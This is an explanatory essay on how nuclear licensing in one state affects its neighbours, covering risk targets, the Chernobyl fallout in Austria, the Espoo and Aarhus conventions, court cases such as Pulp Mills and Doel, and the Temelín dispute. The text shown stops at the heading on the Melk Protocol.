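# Nuclear risk across borders and neighbouring states' lack of a say in licensing

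## What a nuclear licence decides, and for whom

A nuclear power plant needs a licence from the state where it stands (the host state). By granting one, the host state's authorities accept that the danger remaining after all safety measures is low enough to permit the plant. This acceptable-risk decision also affects people abroad, because a severe accident, in which the reactor core is badly damaged and radioactive material may escape, can contaminate land in several countries. People abroad have no vote in the host state and usually little or no part in the licensing. Governments of neighbouring states (any states that an accident could harm, whether or not they share a border with the host state) have fought such decisions for decades. Austria has opposed the Czech plant at Temelín and the British plant at Hinkley Point C, and Lithuania has opposed the Belarusian plant at Ostrovets.

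### The licence and the judgement inside it

Great Britain is a convenient example because its regulator publishes much of the reasoning behind its figures. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor there without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence and has discretion over which conditions safety requires. One standard condition requires the licensed company to produce a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of the principles that guide its inspectors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of the plant's life. The company writes the case and has primary responsibility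 for safety, as the British energy ministry (DESNZ) explains in *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is adequate.

British law requires the operator to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk could justify. ONR sorts the remaining risk into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to lower it.

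No measurement can show where those boundaries belong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards, but they do not bind its member states. The foreword to its *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025) calls safety "a national responsibility". The agency holds that science gives an objective basis for decisions, but that decision makers must still decide how to balance an activity's benefits against its radiation risks.

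*Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes ONR's numerical targets as "a snapshot of the acceptability of risk", given the public's appetite for risk, the benefits of nuclear sites and the risks of other activities. The targets grew out of British public inquiries and policy statements. One of them covers accidents that kill 100 people or more, at once or through later cancers. ONR traces it to the Barnes report of 1990 on an earlier plan for Hinkley Point C, and to the view that an event causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. ONR (2026) intends to update its risk framework after a government expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk delivers its findings, and to publish the revised principles by the end of 2026.

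The British targets are guidance for inspectors and mostly have no legal force, yet they shape what companies build. EDF Energy, for example, adopted them as design objectives in its safety report for the UK version of the EPR, the reactor type under construction at Hinkley Point C.

### Core damage, large releases and the choice of a target

Engineers estimate a reactor's accident risk by probabilistic safety assessment, which has up to three levels. At Level 1, they list the chains of equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards that could damage the core, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year (one year of one reactor's operation). At Level 2, they assess whether the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, would hold in each case. This gives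 the large release frequency, the expected number per reactor-year of radioactive releases serious enough to require emergency measures outside the plant. At Level 3, they estimate the harm to health and the contamination of land and food. According to the IAEA, almost all plants have assessments at the first two levels, but only some plants in some states have one at Level 3, so for many reactors the assessment does not estimate the harm to people at home or abroad.

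Proske, of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, lists a 1982 US core-damage target of 1 in 10,000 a year and a range from the IAEA's advisory group, published in 1988, that starts at the same figure. Targets for large releases are generally stricter, because a sound containment should stop most core-damage accidents from causing releases. Canada, Finland and Japan count a release as large when it exceeds 100 terabecquerels (TBq) of caesium-137, a radioactive metal that loses half its activity in about 30 years. A terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second. Canada's definition and its figure for operating plants follow the IAEA's advisory group.

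These small frequencies add up over many reactors and years. If *f* is the frequency and *n* the number of reactor-years, the chance of at least one large release is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is very nearly *f* × *n* when that product is small. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, one reactor running for 60 years has a 60 × 0.000001 = 0.00006 chance of a large release, or about 0.006%. For twenty such reactors, which together run for 1,200 reactor-years, the chance is about 0.12%, or 1 in 830. With a target ten times looser, the chances are about 0.06% for one reactor and 1.2% for twenty.

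| Large-release target per reactor-year | Where it applies | One reactor, 60 years | Twenty reactors, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Canada, operating plants | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Canada, new plants; Japan | 0.006% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | Finland | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Russia | 0.0006% | 0.012% |

The permitted risk varies a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows, and the host country's regulator sets the target that applies. The comparison is rough, partly because Russia defines a large release by the protective measures it would require rather than by a quantity of caesium. Each target is also a ceiling, and a plant's own calculated risk may be well below it. Some regulators set no numerical target. The IAEA records no quantitative value for France, and for the Czech Republic it gives a definition of a large release (more than 1% of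 the caesium-137 in the core) but no frequency. A country with twenty reactors around it is exposed to their combined risk, but each host state licenses only its own reactors.

All these figures come from models. With some 400 reactors in the world, a frequency of one in a million per reactor per year would mean one large release in about 2,500 years, so nobody can check the number against experience. The multiplication above also assumes that reactors fail independently, which would not hold if an earthquake or flood struck several units on one site. Japan's target excludes releases caused by terrorist attacks, and the IAEA's guide covers the reactor and the spent fuel pool but not other radioactive waste stored at the plant.

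Estimates of what happens after a release are even less certain. In ONR's illustrative figures for a release of radioactive iodine from a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, the estimated amount escaping could be wrong by a factor of 5 to 50 and the modelled spread through the air by a factor of 10. Studies that vary the models' inputs generally understate the total error, because they leave out what the modellers do not know. ONR advises that safety cases should not rely heavily on absolute estimates of risk that lack empirical support. The calculations are still useful for finding a design's weak points and comparing safety measures, but they are a poor basis for assuring a neighbouring state that the risk is exactly one in a million.

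### Chernobyl's fallout in Austria

Measurements confirm that fallout crosses borders. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the radioactive cloud reached Austria after about 80 hours, according to the national weather service, GeoSphere Austria. Rain washed caesium and other substances out of the air and onto the ground. Salzburg, Upper Austria, Styria and Carinthia received the most. In Vienna, about 1,000 kilometres from the reactor, the IAEA recorded a maximum total activity of 102 kilobecquerels per square metre (kBq/m²) in grass samples on 3 May. By 31 days after the accident, it had fallen to about 1.5 kBq/m².

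Caesium-137 lasts much longer. *Contamination of Austrian soil with caesium-137* (Bossew, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) gives a national average of 21 kBq/m². Chernobyl accounted for 18.7 of this, about eight times the 2.3 from global fallout. Published peak values differ somewhat. AGES, the Austrian health and food safety agency, gives just over 150 kBq/m² in *environmental monitoring 2024*. *Aftermath of the Chernobyl Accident in France* (2006), from the French radiation safety institute IRSN, gives up to 185 for Austria and Scandinavia, and Bossew and colleagues give nearly 200. Soil near Chernobyl exceeded 1,480 kBq/m². Outside Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, only parts of Scandinavia had values above 200, according to *Strahlen*, published by the province of Styria (Land Steiermark).

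Bossew and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the caesium-137 released from Chernobyl fell on Austria. That was 1,600 TBq, sixteen times the whole release that Finland or Japan would class as large. A large release frequency therefore covers both accidents that might affect only the surrounding district and accidents that contaminate a country three borders away. It also does not predict fallout in any given place, which depends on wind and rain. The Austrian measurements show how far a very large release can travel, but not how likely one is at a modern plant. Chernobyl's reactor lacked the kind of containment that surrounds the reactors at Temelín.

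About half the caesium is still in the soil. AGES found no levels relevant to health in its 2024 samples. It also found no new discharges from nuclear plants in the programme it has run since 1992 to detect emissions from Temelín. However, small routine discharges do seem to cross the border. Since about 1985, the river Thaya has carried raised levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, where it re-enters Austria. AGES presumes the source is in the Czech Republic, where the Dukovany nuclear plant stands on a tributary.

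### Who bears the risk and who receives the benefit

The host state gets most of the electricity, jobs and taxes a plant produces. Its citizens also bear the largest individual risks, because they live closest, but they can vote out the government that accepted those risks for them. Neighbouring states share the accident risk and the expense of monitoring and emergency planning. They may also benefit, since electricity flows across borders and a reactor that replaces a coal plant spares them its smoke. How much they value these benefits depends partly on what they think of nuclear power.

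In a November 1978 referendum, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up their country's finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Austria has rejected nuclear power ever since.

Regulators already treat benefit as relevant to how much risk a person may bear. For the rarest faults that a plant's design must withstand, ONR sets a limit of 500 millisieverts (a measure of radiation dose) for people on the site and 100 for people off it. It says the limits are separate because workers benefit directly from the site. By the same reasoning, people abroad, who usually benefit least, might expect the strictest limit, but ONR has no separate category for them.

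One of ONR's risk calculations excludes deaths abroad. Its target for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a frequency of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and below 1 in 10 million its inspectors seek no further improvement. For this target, ONR's guide limits the estimate of deaths to the UK population, over 100 years. An accident that killed 90 people in the UK and 50 in France would therefore fall below the threshold, though the guide warns inspectors not to overlook accidents that narrowly miss it. The ONR draft of July 2026 keeps both frequencies, but its risk chapter includes deaths "both on and off the site" and sets no territorial limit.

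The omission matters less for any single foreigner than it may appear, because ONR also limits the risk to the most exposed individual off the site. That person usually lives near the fence, and a plant that is safe enough for them will be safer still for someone several hundred kilometres away. The British count still leaves out the number of people abroad whom one accident could harm.

### Four degrees of voice

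A neighbouring state could have one of four degrees of involvement in the host's decision. In the weakest, the host only informs the neighbour. It announces that it plans a reactor, supplies data about it and gives warning if something goes wrong, so the neighbour can prepare but cannot influence the licence. If the host must consult the neighbour, it has to invite objections and consider them before it decides, but it can still decide as it had intended.

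A consent requirement and a veto both let the neighbour stop the plant, but they differ in what happens if the neighbour does nothing. Under a consent requirement, the host may not license the plant until the neighbour agrees, so silence holds up the project, whereas under a veto the project goes ahead unless the neighbour objects. A host that needs consent therefore has reason to make an offer at the start, such as extra safety equipment or a share in inspections, while a host facing a veto can wait to see whether the neighbour uses it.

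A host state that only has to inform and consult its neighbours still decides how much risk is acceptable. Requiring the neighbours' consent, or giving them a veto, would in practice hand that decision to whichever state tolerated the least risk. Whether neighbours are owed that much is disputed. The main treaty on the subject, the Espoo Convention of 1991, requires states to consult their neighbours but not to obtain their consent.

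## What international law gives a neighbouring state

The Espoo Convention rests on two older principles that are in tension. The first is a state's freedom to choose its energy sources, which EU law expressly protects in Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The second is the no-harm rule, which limits that freedom by requiring a state to take care that activities on its territory do not significantly harm other states. This rule is part of customary international law, which binds states through their settled practice rather than through a treaty. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1972, combines both principles without giving either priority. States have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states.

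The no-harm rule requires the host state to exercise due diligence, or reasonable care. According to the International Law Commission (2001), a group of jurists who develop and codify law for the UN General Assembly, the host must do its best to prevent significant harm or to reduce the risk as far as possible, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur. A severe accident would therefore not prove a breach by itself. The neighbour would have to show that the host had been careless. After a fire at the Sandoz company poisoned the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had been careless in regulating its chemical industry.

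In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed damages from Britain over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy, and the two states disagreed about how much care Britain had owed. Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, and the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The tribunal leaned towards the American view. A host state today therefore cannot satisfy its neighbour merely by showing that it treats foreigners no worse than its own citizens. The Commission measures care against accepted international standards, which gives the IAEA's non-binding safety standards some legal weight.

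### Pulp Mills and the rulings that followed

In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, made impact assessment part of the no-harm rule. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the river, which forms the border with Argentina, and the Finnish company Botnia had built one of them at Fray Bentos. A 1975 treaty obliged each country to notify the other of such works through a joint river commission. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border. A state that omits the assessment has not exercised due diligence. McIntyre points out in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the Court linked notifying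 the neighbour to the same duty.

General international law does not specify what an assessment must cover, so each state decides that in its own legislation or when it authorises the project. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention for more detailed requirements, but neither Argentina nor Uruguay was a party to it. The Court also found that none of the instruments Argentina invoked required consultation with the affected populations, although it was satisfied that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks of the river.

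The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by issuing the initial environmental authorisations before notifying Argentina, and by authorising construction while the treaty's negotiation period was still running. It held that a state may neither authorise nor begin works during that period, not even the foundations, because doing so would make the talks pointless. Once the period had expired without agreement, however, Uruguay was free to build at its own risk. The Court refused to read the treaty as giving judges the final decision on whether the mill should be built.

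Argentina asked the Court to order the mill dismantled. The Court declined because it considered its finding of wrongful conduct sufficient redress for the procedural breaches, and it found no proof that the mill's discharges exceeded the river commission's limits. The mill kept running, which shows that a neighbouring state can win a case about notification without stopping the plant from operating.

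The International Court of Justice set out the steps a state must follow in 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must first determine whether a planned activity risks significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith where that is necessary to find preventive measures. The Court applied this rule to activities in general, not only industrial ones, and found that Costa Rica had broken it by building a road along a border river without an assessment. The rule is weak for neighbours because the duty to consult depends on an assessment that the host state itself conducts.

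The standard of care rose again on 23 July 2025 with the Court's advisory opinion on climate change, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025). The Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers emissions, although some governments had argued that it did not because the effects of emissions are cumulative and global. It also restated the duty in terms that apply well beyond the climate. According to an analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. Precaution is also part of due diligence, so a state that disregards plausible indications of a risk is already in breach.

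Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one has strong political support. In May 2026 the General Assembly affirmed it as an authoritative contribution to clarifying existing law and called on all states to comply (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). The vote was 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions (AllAfrica, 2026), and Belarus and Russia voted against. The new wording gives neighbours of a nuclear plant only limited help, because a severe accident is very unlikely but very serious, and the Court offered no formula for weighing probability against seriousness.

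### The Espoo procedure from notification to follow-up

For the states that have joined it, the Espoo Convention supplies much of the detail that customary law leaves open. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes its text as the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991). An appendix lists the covered activities, including nuclear power stations and all but the smallest research reactors. If a listed activity is likely to cause a significant adverse impact across a border, the host must complete an impact assessment before deciding whether to approve it. Host and neighbour can easily disagree about what "likely" means, as in the dispute over Hinkley Point C, because every official calculation finds a severe accident unlikely.

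Under Article 3, the host must first notify any state it considers may be affected, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project, what the host knows about effects abroad and the kind of decision it may take, and sets a reasonable deadline for a reply. If a neighbour declines to take part or misses the deadline, the rest of the procedure does not apply.

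A neighbour that receives no notice can demand information and talks. If the two governments still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either may take the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each side appoints one, and those two choose a president from outside both countries. The host cannot block the inquiry by refusing to appoint its expert, because UNECE's executive secretary can then appoint one. The commission has two months to give its opinion, which it may extend by up to two more. The opinion is advisory and addresses only whether significant harm is likely, not whether the plant is safe enough.

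Where the host state has a scoping stage, it next decides what the developer's report must cover, such as which accidents and which alternatives to the plant. The original treaty gave the neighbour no part in scoping. An amendment adopted in 2004 adds an opportunity to participate "to the extent appropriate". It appears in the Swiss government's German edition of the treaty, *Übereinkommen über die Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung im grenzüberschreitenden Rahmen* (1991), and took effect for Switzerland only in 2017. If the developer leaves out a severe accident at this stage, it is difficult for a neighbour to have it included later.

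The developer's documentation must contain at least nine items. Several are useful to a foreign critic: reasonable alternatives, including not building at all; the methods and assumptions behind the predictions; and gaps in knowledge found during the assessment. The host sends the documentation to the neighbour, and both governments arrange for people in the affected areas to see it and comment. The neighbour's public must have an opportunity to take part equivalent to that of the host's own public. But national rules on commercial secrecy and national security still apply, and for a reactor they can let the host withhold the analyses of sabotage or aircraft impact that a neighbour most wants to read.

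Once the documentation is complete, Article 5 obliges the host to consult the neighbouring government without undue delay. The two governments may discuss alternatives, including abandoning the project, and ways to reduce the harm and monitor the results at the host's expense. They agree at the start on a reasonable length for the talks.

Article 6 leaves the final decision to the host state. The host must take "due account" of the assessment, the public's comments and the consultations, and it must send the neighbour its decision with the reasons. It therefore has to answer the objections, but it may reject all of them. After that, the neighbour can only request further consultations on whether to revise the decision, and only if significant new information about the effects abroad emerges before work begins.

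After the decision, either government may ask for a post-project analysis under Article 7, which can check whether the operator is meeting the conditions of approval and whether the predictions were right. The two governments must decide together whether to carry one out and how extensive it should be. A UNECE guide marks this stage as optional. If the analysis reveals significant harm abroad, or a factor that may cause it, the governments must consult each other on measures, but the host state remains in charge of the plant.

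Enforcement is equally limited. Parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if both have accepted the same route in advance. A neighbour without that option can complain to the Implementation Committee, which examines whether a state has complied and reports to the meeting of all parties. The committee cannot suspend or annul a licence, though its findings against the United Kingdom and Belarus caused difficulty for both governments.

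### Aarhus, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and Euratom

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives rights to people and their associations rather than to governments. Anyone may request environmental information without having to state an interest. The public concerned may take part in decisions on listed activities, including nuclear power stations, early, while all options are still open. Article 3 forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile, so a resident of Linz has the same rights in a Czech procedure as an equally affected resident of Prague.

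As under Espoo, the authority must take due account of the comments but can still approve the project. Aarhus adds access to the host's courts, which can review whether a permit is lawful and may annul it, a power no Espoo body has. A foreign objector must still meet the national rules on who may sue and bring the case in a foreign language, usually at considerable expense. Members of the public can also complain to the Aarhus compliance committee without their government's support.

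The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers only reactors. Article 17 requires a state planning one to have procedures for consulting other parties to the convention that are in the vicinity and likely to be affected. On request, it must give them enough information to assess for themselves how the plant would affect safety on their territory. Kirchner (2014), in *Grenzüberschreitende Umweltrisiken und internationale Konsultations- und Kooperationspflichten*, counts this as a treaty right to consultation. The article does not define "vicinity", although fallout can travel far, as it did from Chernobyl. The convention relies on meetings at which governments review one another's reports, and it sets no penalty for a state that ignores its neighbours.

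Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty requires each EU member state to send the European Commission data on any plan to discharge radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan might contaminate the water, soil or air of another member state. The Commission also asks for data on accidental releases. It consults a group of experts and gives its opinion within six months.

German local authorities and environmental groups disputed the timing of this duty in the 1980s, when they challenged the French plant at Cattenom, close to Luxembourg and the Saarland. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that France had to supply the data before it authorised the discharges, because a later opinion could hardly influence them. The opinion is not binding, and the neighbouring state has no formal part in writing it.

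Euratom's 2009 nuclear safety directive, which the EU strengthened in 2014 after the Fukushima accident, affects the content of the host's decision more directly. New plants must be designed with the objective of avoiding large releases and releases too early for emergency services to respond in time. For older reactors, the same objective guides reasonably practicable improvements. The directive also requires national regulators to cooperate with their counterparts in nearby member states and to review one another's work on a chosen safety topic at least every six years. It sets no maximum frequency for a large release, so national targets still differ.

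### The Commission's articles of 2001

The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm are the most complete attempt to state the general rules for hazardous but lawful activities. Their definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which settles the argument over "likely" in the neighbour's favour. The articles do not require a shared border. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial.

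The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". This excludes damage from monetary, social or economic policy. The harm must result from the activity itself through natural laws, not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example, a weapons stockpile carries a physical risk of explosion, but the use of those weapons in a war would depend on someone's choice. Fallout clearly meets the criterion, but a fall in property prices across the border caused only by fear of a reactor probably does not.

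Under Article 8, a host whose assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm must notify the neighbour and send it the technical information. The host must then wait up to six months for the neighbour's response before deciding whether to authorise the plant. This period is more definite than Espoo's "reasonable time" and lets the neighbour study the plant, but the neighbour can't use it to stop the plant, because even a negative reply ends the wait.

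Consultation follows under Article 9, and both sides must seek a solution that balances their interests fairly. Article 10 lists what they should consider:

- the degree of risk and the means of preventing or repairing the harm;
- the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the host, compared with the potential harm to the neighbour;
- the risk to the environment and the possibility of restoring it;
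- how far each side is willing to contribute to the costs of prevention;
- whether the activity would stay economically viable with those costs, and whether the host could carry it out elsewhere or replace it;
- the standards that the neighbour applies to comparable activities at home, and those of regional or international practice.

The Commission gives no factor a fixed weight, so states can use the list to argue their case, but it doesn't settle the outcome. A host can point to its electricity supply, and a neighbour to the land it might lose. Under the item on costs, the two can agree that the host pays for the protection it already owes and the neighbour helps pay for anything more. The last item makes it hard for a neighbour to demand stricter standards abroad than it applies at home. Austria has no nuclear plants, so nobody can accuse it of running similar reactors less safely, but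 it also has no domestic reactor standard to offer as a model.

If the consultations fail, the host may authorise the activity, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account. The Commission states explicitly that neighbours have no veto. It cites the 1957 *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between Spain and France, in which the tribunal warned that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. The neighbour keeps its other legal rights, including the right to request an impartial fact-finding commission.

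The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's special rapporteur for the work, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The United Nations' official project page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no resulting treaty. States can still cite the articles as evidence of customary law, as Uruguay did in Pulp Mills to support its claim that Argentina had no veto.

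### The argument for a right of co-decision

Some German-speaking lawyers have argued that a state next to a nuclear plant has a right to more than consultation. Kirchner, using Temelín as his example, concedes that no treaty forbids reactors near borders. He finds no customary ban either, because many states run or plan such plants and neighbouring governments, as distinct from their citizens, seldom protest officially.

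A reactor just across the border forces the neighbouring state to prepare for an accident with emergency plans and protective measures. Following Günther Handl's 1992 book on transboundary nuclear risk, Kirchner treats this as an interference in the neighbour's sovereignty so serious that it requires the neighbour's agreement. He concludes that the neighbour has a right of co-decision, unless it exposes the host to the same kind of danger. He also draws on a 1973 essay by Albrecht Randelzhofer and Bruno Simma. By its reasoning, an exceptionally dangerous activity is unlawful if it is so close to a border that an accident would be as catastrophic abroad as at home.

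Kirchner then asks whether climate change could excuse a host that builds without consulting its neighbours. International law accepts a plea of necessity when an act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. He accepts that global warming is such a danger but rejects the plea, because the host could reduce its emissions by other means or build the reactor 100 kilometres further inland, even if that would be harder. He also argues that good cooperation after construction does not cure the breach. If it did, hosts would have an incentive to avoid opposition during planning and share information later.

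The sovereignty argument identifies a real burden, but it does not establish a rule of present law. Kirchner's authorities for co-decision include the *Lake Lanoux* award, yet the tribunal in that case rejected Spain's claim that France needed its prior agreement. The International Court of Justice allowed Uruguay to build after negotiations had failed, and the Commission refused neighbours a veto even over exceptionally hazardous activities. Kirchner himself notes that there is no general requirement of agreement, and he concludes only that building a plant near a border without prior consultation is unlawful.

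If state practice, in the form of the many existing border reactors, is evidence against a customary ban, it is also evidence against a customary right of co-decision, unless the host states obtained their neighbours' agreement because they believed the law required it. The sovereignty argument also has no obvious limit in distance. Austria has prepared for accidents far beyond its borders, and if the need to prepare gave a state a right of co-decision, most European reactors would require the consent of several governments. Handl and Kirchner make a serious case for changing the law, but the neighbour's enforceable right is still a right to be consulted.

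### Older reactors and lifetime extensions

Most European reactors received their first licences before the Espoo Convention took effect in 1997, so neighbouring states could not use its procedure then. Many of those reactors have since reached the end of their planned lives, and a decision to keep them running prolongs the accident risk for another ten or twenty years. Whether neighbours get a say in that decision depends on the treaty's definition of a proposed activity, which includes "any major change to an activity" if an authority has to decide on it. Host states have often argued that continuing to produce electricity is not a change.

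The parties to the Espoo Convention first rejected that argument in 2014, when they endorsed a finding that Ukraine should have applied the procedure before extending the operation of two reactors at Rivne. The argument later failed under EU law too, in a case about Doel, a Belgian plant near Antwerp, a few kilometres from the Netherlands. Belgium had planned to shut the two oldest reactors there in 2015 but passed a law that year to let them run until 2025. The operator was to spend about €700 million on upgrades. Two Belgian environmental groups challenged the law because Belgium had not carried out an impact assessment.

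On 29 July 2019, in case C-411/17, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the groups. It held that the extension and the upgrades were inseparable and together formed a "project" under the EU directive on environmental impact assessment. Belgium should have assessed the project before parliament adopted the law, and because the plant is near the border, the Netherlands had to be able to take part. The court relied heavily on the physical works, so there is some doubt about whether the ruling covers an extension that needs none.

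The judges also ruled that a national court could keep an unlawful extension in force temporarily if annulling it would create a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that the country could not avert by other means, including imports. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, to give the government time to carry out the missing assessment. The reactors kept running. As in Pulp Mills, the objectors proved a procedural breach but won only a procedural remedy.

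In December 2020, the Espoo parties endorsed guidance on lifetime extensions. It describes typical cases, such as the expiry of a time-limited licence or of an important component's design life, and discusses when an extension amounts to a major change. The guidance is not binding and leaves that judgement to each case. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that the Netherlands had broken the convention by never consulting the public on the decision to run its Borssele reactor until 2033.

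The Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia is an example of a lifetime extension under these rules. Its single reactor began commercial operation in 1983, and its owners wanted to run it for 60 years instead of 40. Slovenia held a transboundary assessment with participants including Austria, Croatia, Hungary and Italy, and in January 2023 it gave environmental approval for operation until 2043. Neighbours could comment even though the reactor had started up long before the Espoo Convention existed, but Slovenia made the decision.

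### Ireland and the MOX plant

Ireland tested how far international tribunals would go to protect a neighbouring state when it challenged a plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. The plant made mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive discharges into the sea, accidents, and attacks on ships carrying nuclear material. It also objected that the plant's environmental statement dated from 1993 and that Britain had not cooperated properly. The British government nevertheless approved the plant's operation in October 2001.

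Ireland first sought the full versions of consultants' reports on the plant's economic case, which Britain had published with the commercial details removed. It brought its claim under the OSPAR Convention, a treaty on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. In July 2003, a majority of the arbitrators dismissed the claim. They held that the missing passages about production and sales were not information on the state of the sea, so the treaty gave Ireland no right to them. A neighbouring state could therefore be entitled to data on pollution but still be unable to check whether the plant's benefits justified the pollution.

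In its second case, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Ireland challenged the plant itself. While an arbitral tribunal was being formed, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg to suspend the British authorisation. The judges refused on 3 December 2001 because they did not find the situation urgent enough to require an order in the short time before the arbitrators could act. Britain had assured them that starting the plant would bring no additional shipments of radioactive material in the coming months.

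The judges did, however, order Ireland and Britain to cooperate, although neither government had requested this order. The two states had to exchange further information on possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures to prevent pollution. The judges described cooperation as a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution. Britain therefore had to consult Ireland while the disputed plant started up. In June 2003, the arbitral tribunal left the order in place but refused Ireland's request for stronger measures, such as limits on discharges, because Ireland had not shown that serious harm to the sea was imminent.

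The arbitrators then suspended the case because much of it might fall under EU law, and they never ruled on whether Britain had breached its duties. The European Commission sued Ireland for going to an outside tribunal. In May 2006, the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law, which requires member states to bring disputes about the EU and Euratom treaties only to that court. The ruling also covered parts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because the EU had joined it. Ireland withdrew its claim in 2007.

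The EU has also joined the Espoo and Aarhus conventions. An EU member that wants to sue another member over a nuclear plant must therefore usually do so at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, even where an international treaty appears to offer a different court. The MOX plant produced far less fuel than planned, and its owner announced its closure in August 2011, after the Fukushima accident put its Japanese customers' orders in doubt.

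## Temelín and the agreements of Melk and Brussels

Ireland took its dispute over Sellafield to tribunals, but Austria had more leverage over Temelín because the Czech Republic needed Austria's consent to join the EU. In 2000 and 2001, Austria used this leverage to obtain two agreements on the plant, neither of which stopped it from operating.

### A Soviet design with American controls

Czechoslovakia began building Temelín, in South Bohemia, in 1987. It planned four VVER-1000 reactors, a Soviet type of pressurised water reactor with a containment. After the end of communist rule the government gave up two, and in 1993 the Czech government decided to complete the other two. The electricity company ČEZ hired the American firm Westinghouse to supply the fuel and a digital control system in place of the Soviet ones. The refit removed known weaknesses of the design, but it also combined Soviet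 and American engineering in one plant, and only the start-up tests could confirm that the parts worked together.

Press reports give different distances from Temelín to Austria. *Neighbors Agree on Nuclear Power Plant*, a report on the 2001 agreement by the German broadcaster DW, gives 50 kilometres. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2000) gives 60, and other accounts give 80. On a map, the shortest straight line from the reactors to Austria runs about 50 kilometres south-east to the north-western corner of Lower Austria. The province of Upper Austria, where opposition was strongest, begins about 60 kilometres away, which may explain RFE/RL's figure, but 80 kilometres is too far for either province.

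*Encircled but Managing* (Žemla, 2021), a master's thesis based on diplomatic archives in Vienna and Prague, finds that Austria was uninterested in Czechoslovak reactors until 1977, was concerned about them from 1978 and rejected them only after Chernobyl. In October 1989, a few weeks before the communist government fell, Austria and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty on exchanging nuclear information. It gave Austria data about Czechoslovak plants but no influence over licences.

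### Blockades and the threat to EU accession

ČEZ was ready to start the first reactor in the autumn of 2000. Austrian protesters began blocking road crossings into the Czech Republic in September and continued after the reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 11 October. The next day, the upper house of the Austrian parliament demanded that start-up go no further until the two sides had settled all open questions about safety and environmental effects. Its resolution, *Entschließung des Bundesrates vom 12. Oktober 2000* (Austrian Parliament, 2000), also linked the energy and environment chapters of the Czech accession talks to Temelín.

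Candidate states negotiated with the EU in 31 policy areas, or chapters. Any existing member could hold up the whole process, because closing each chapter required their unanimous agreement. The far-right Freedom Party, the junior partner in Austria's governing coalition, threatened to veto Czech entry unless Temelín shut down. Chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel's People's Party supported enlargement and was willing to settle for safety commitments. The EU had required other candidates to close some older Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of accession, but it did not require the Czech Republic to close Temelín.

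### The Melk Protocol

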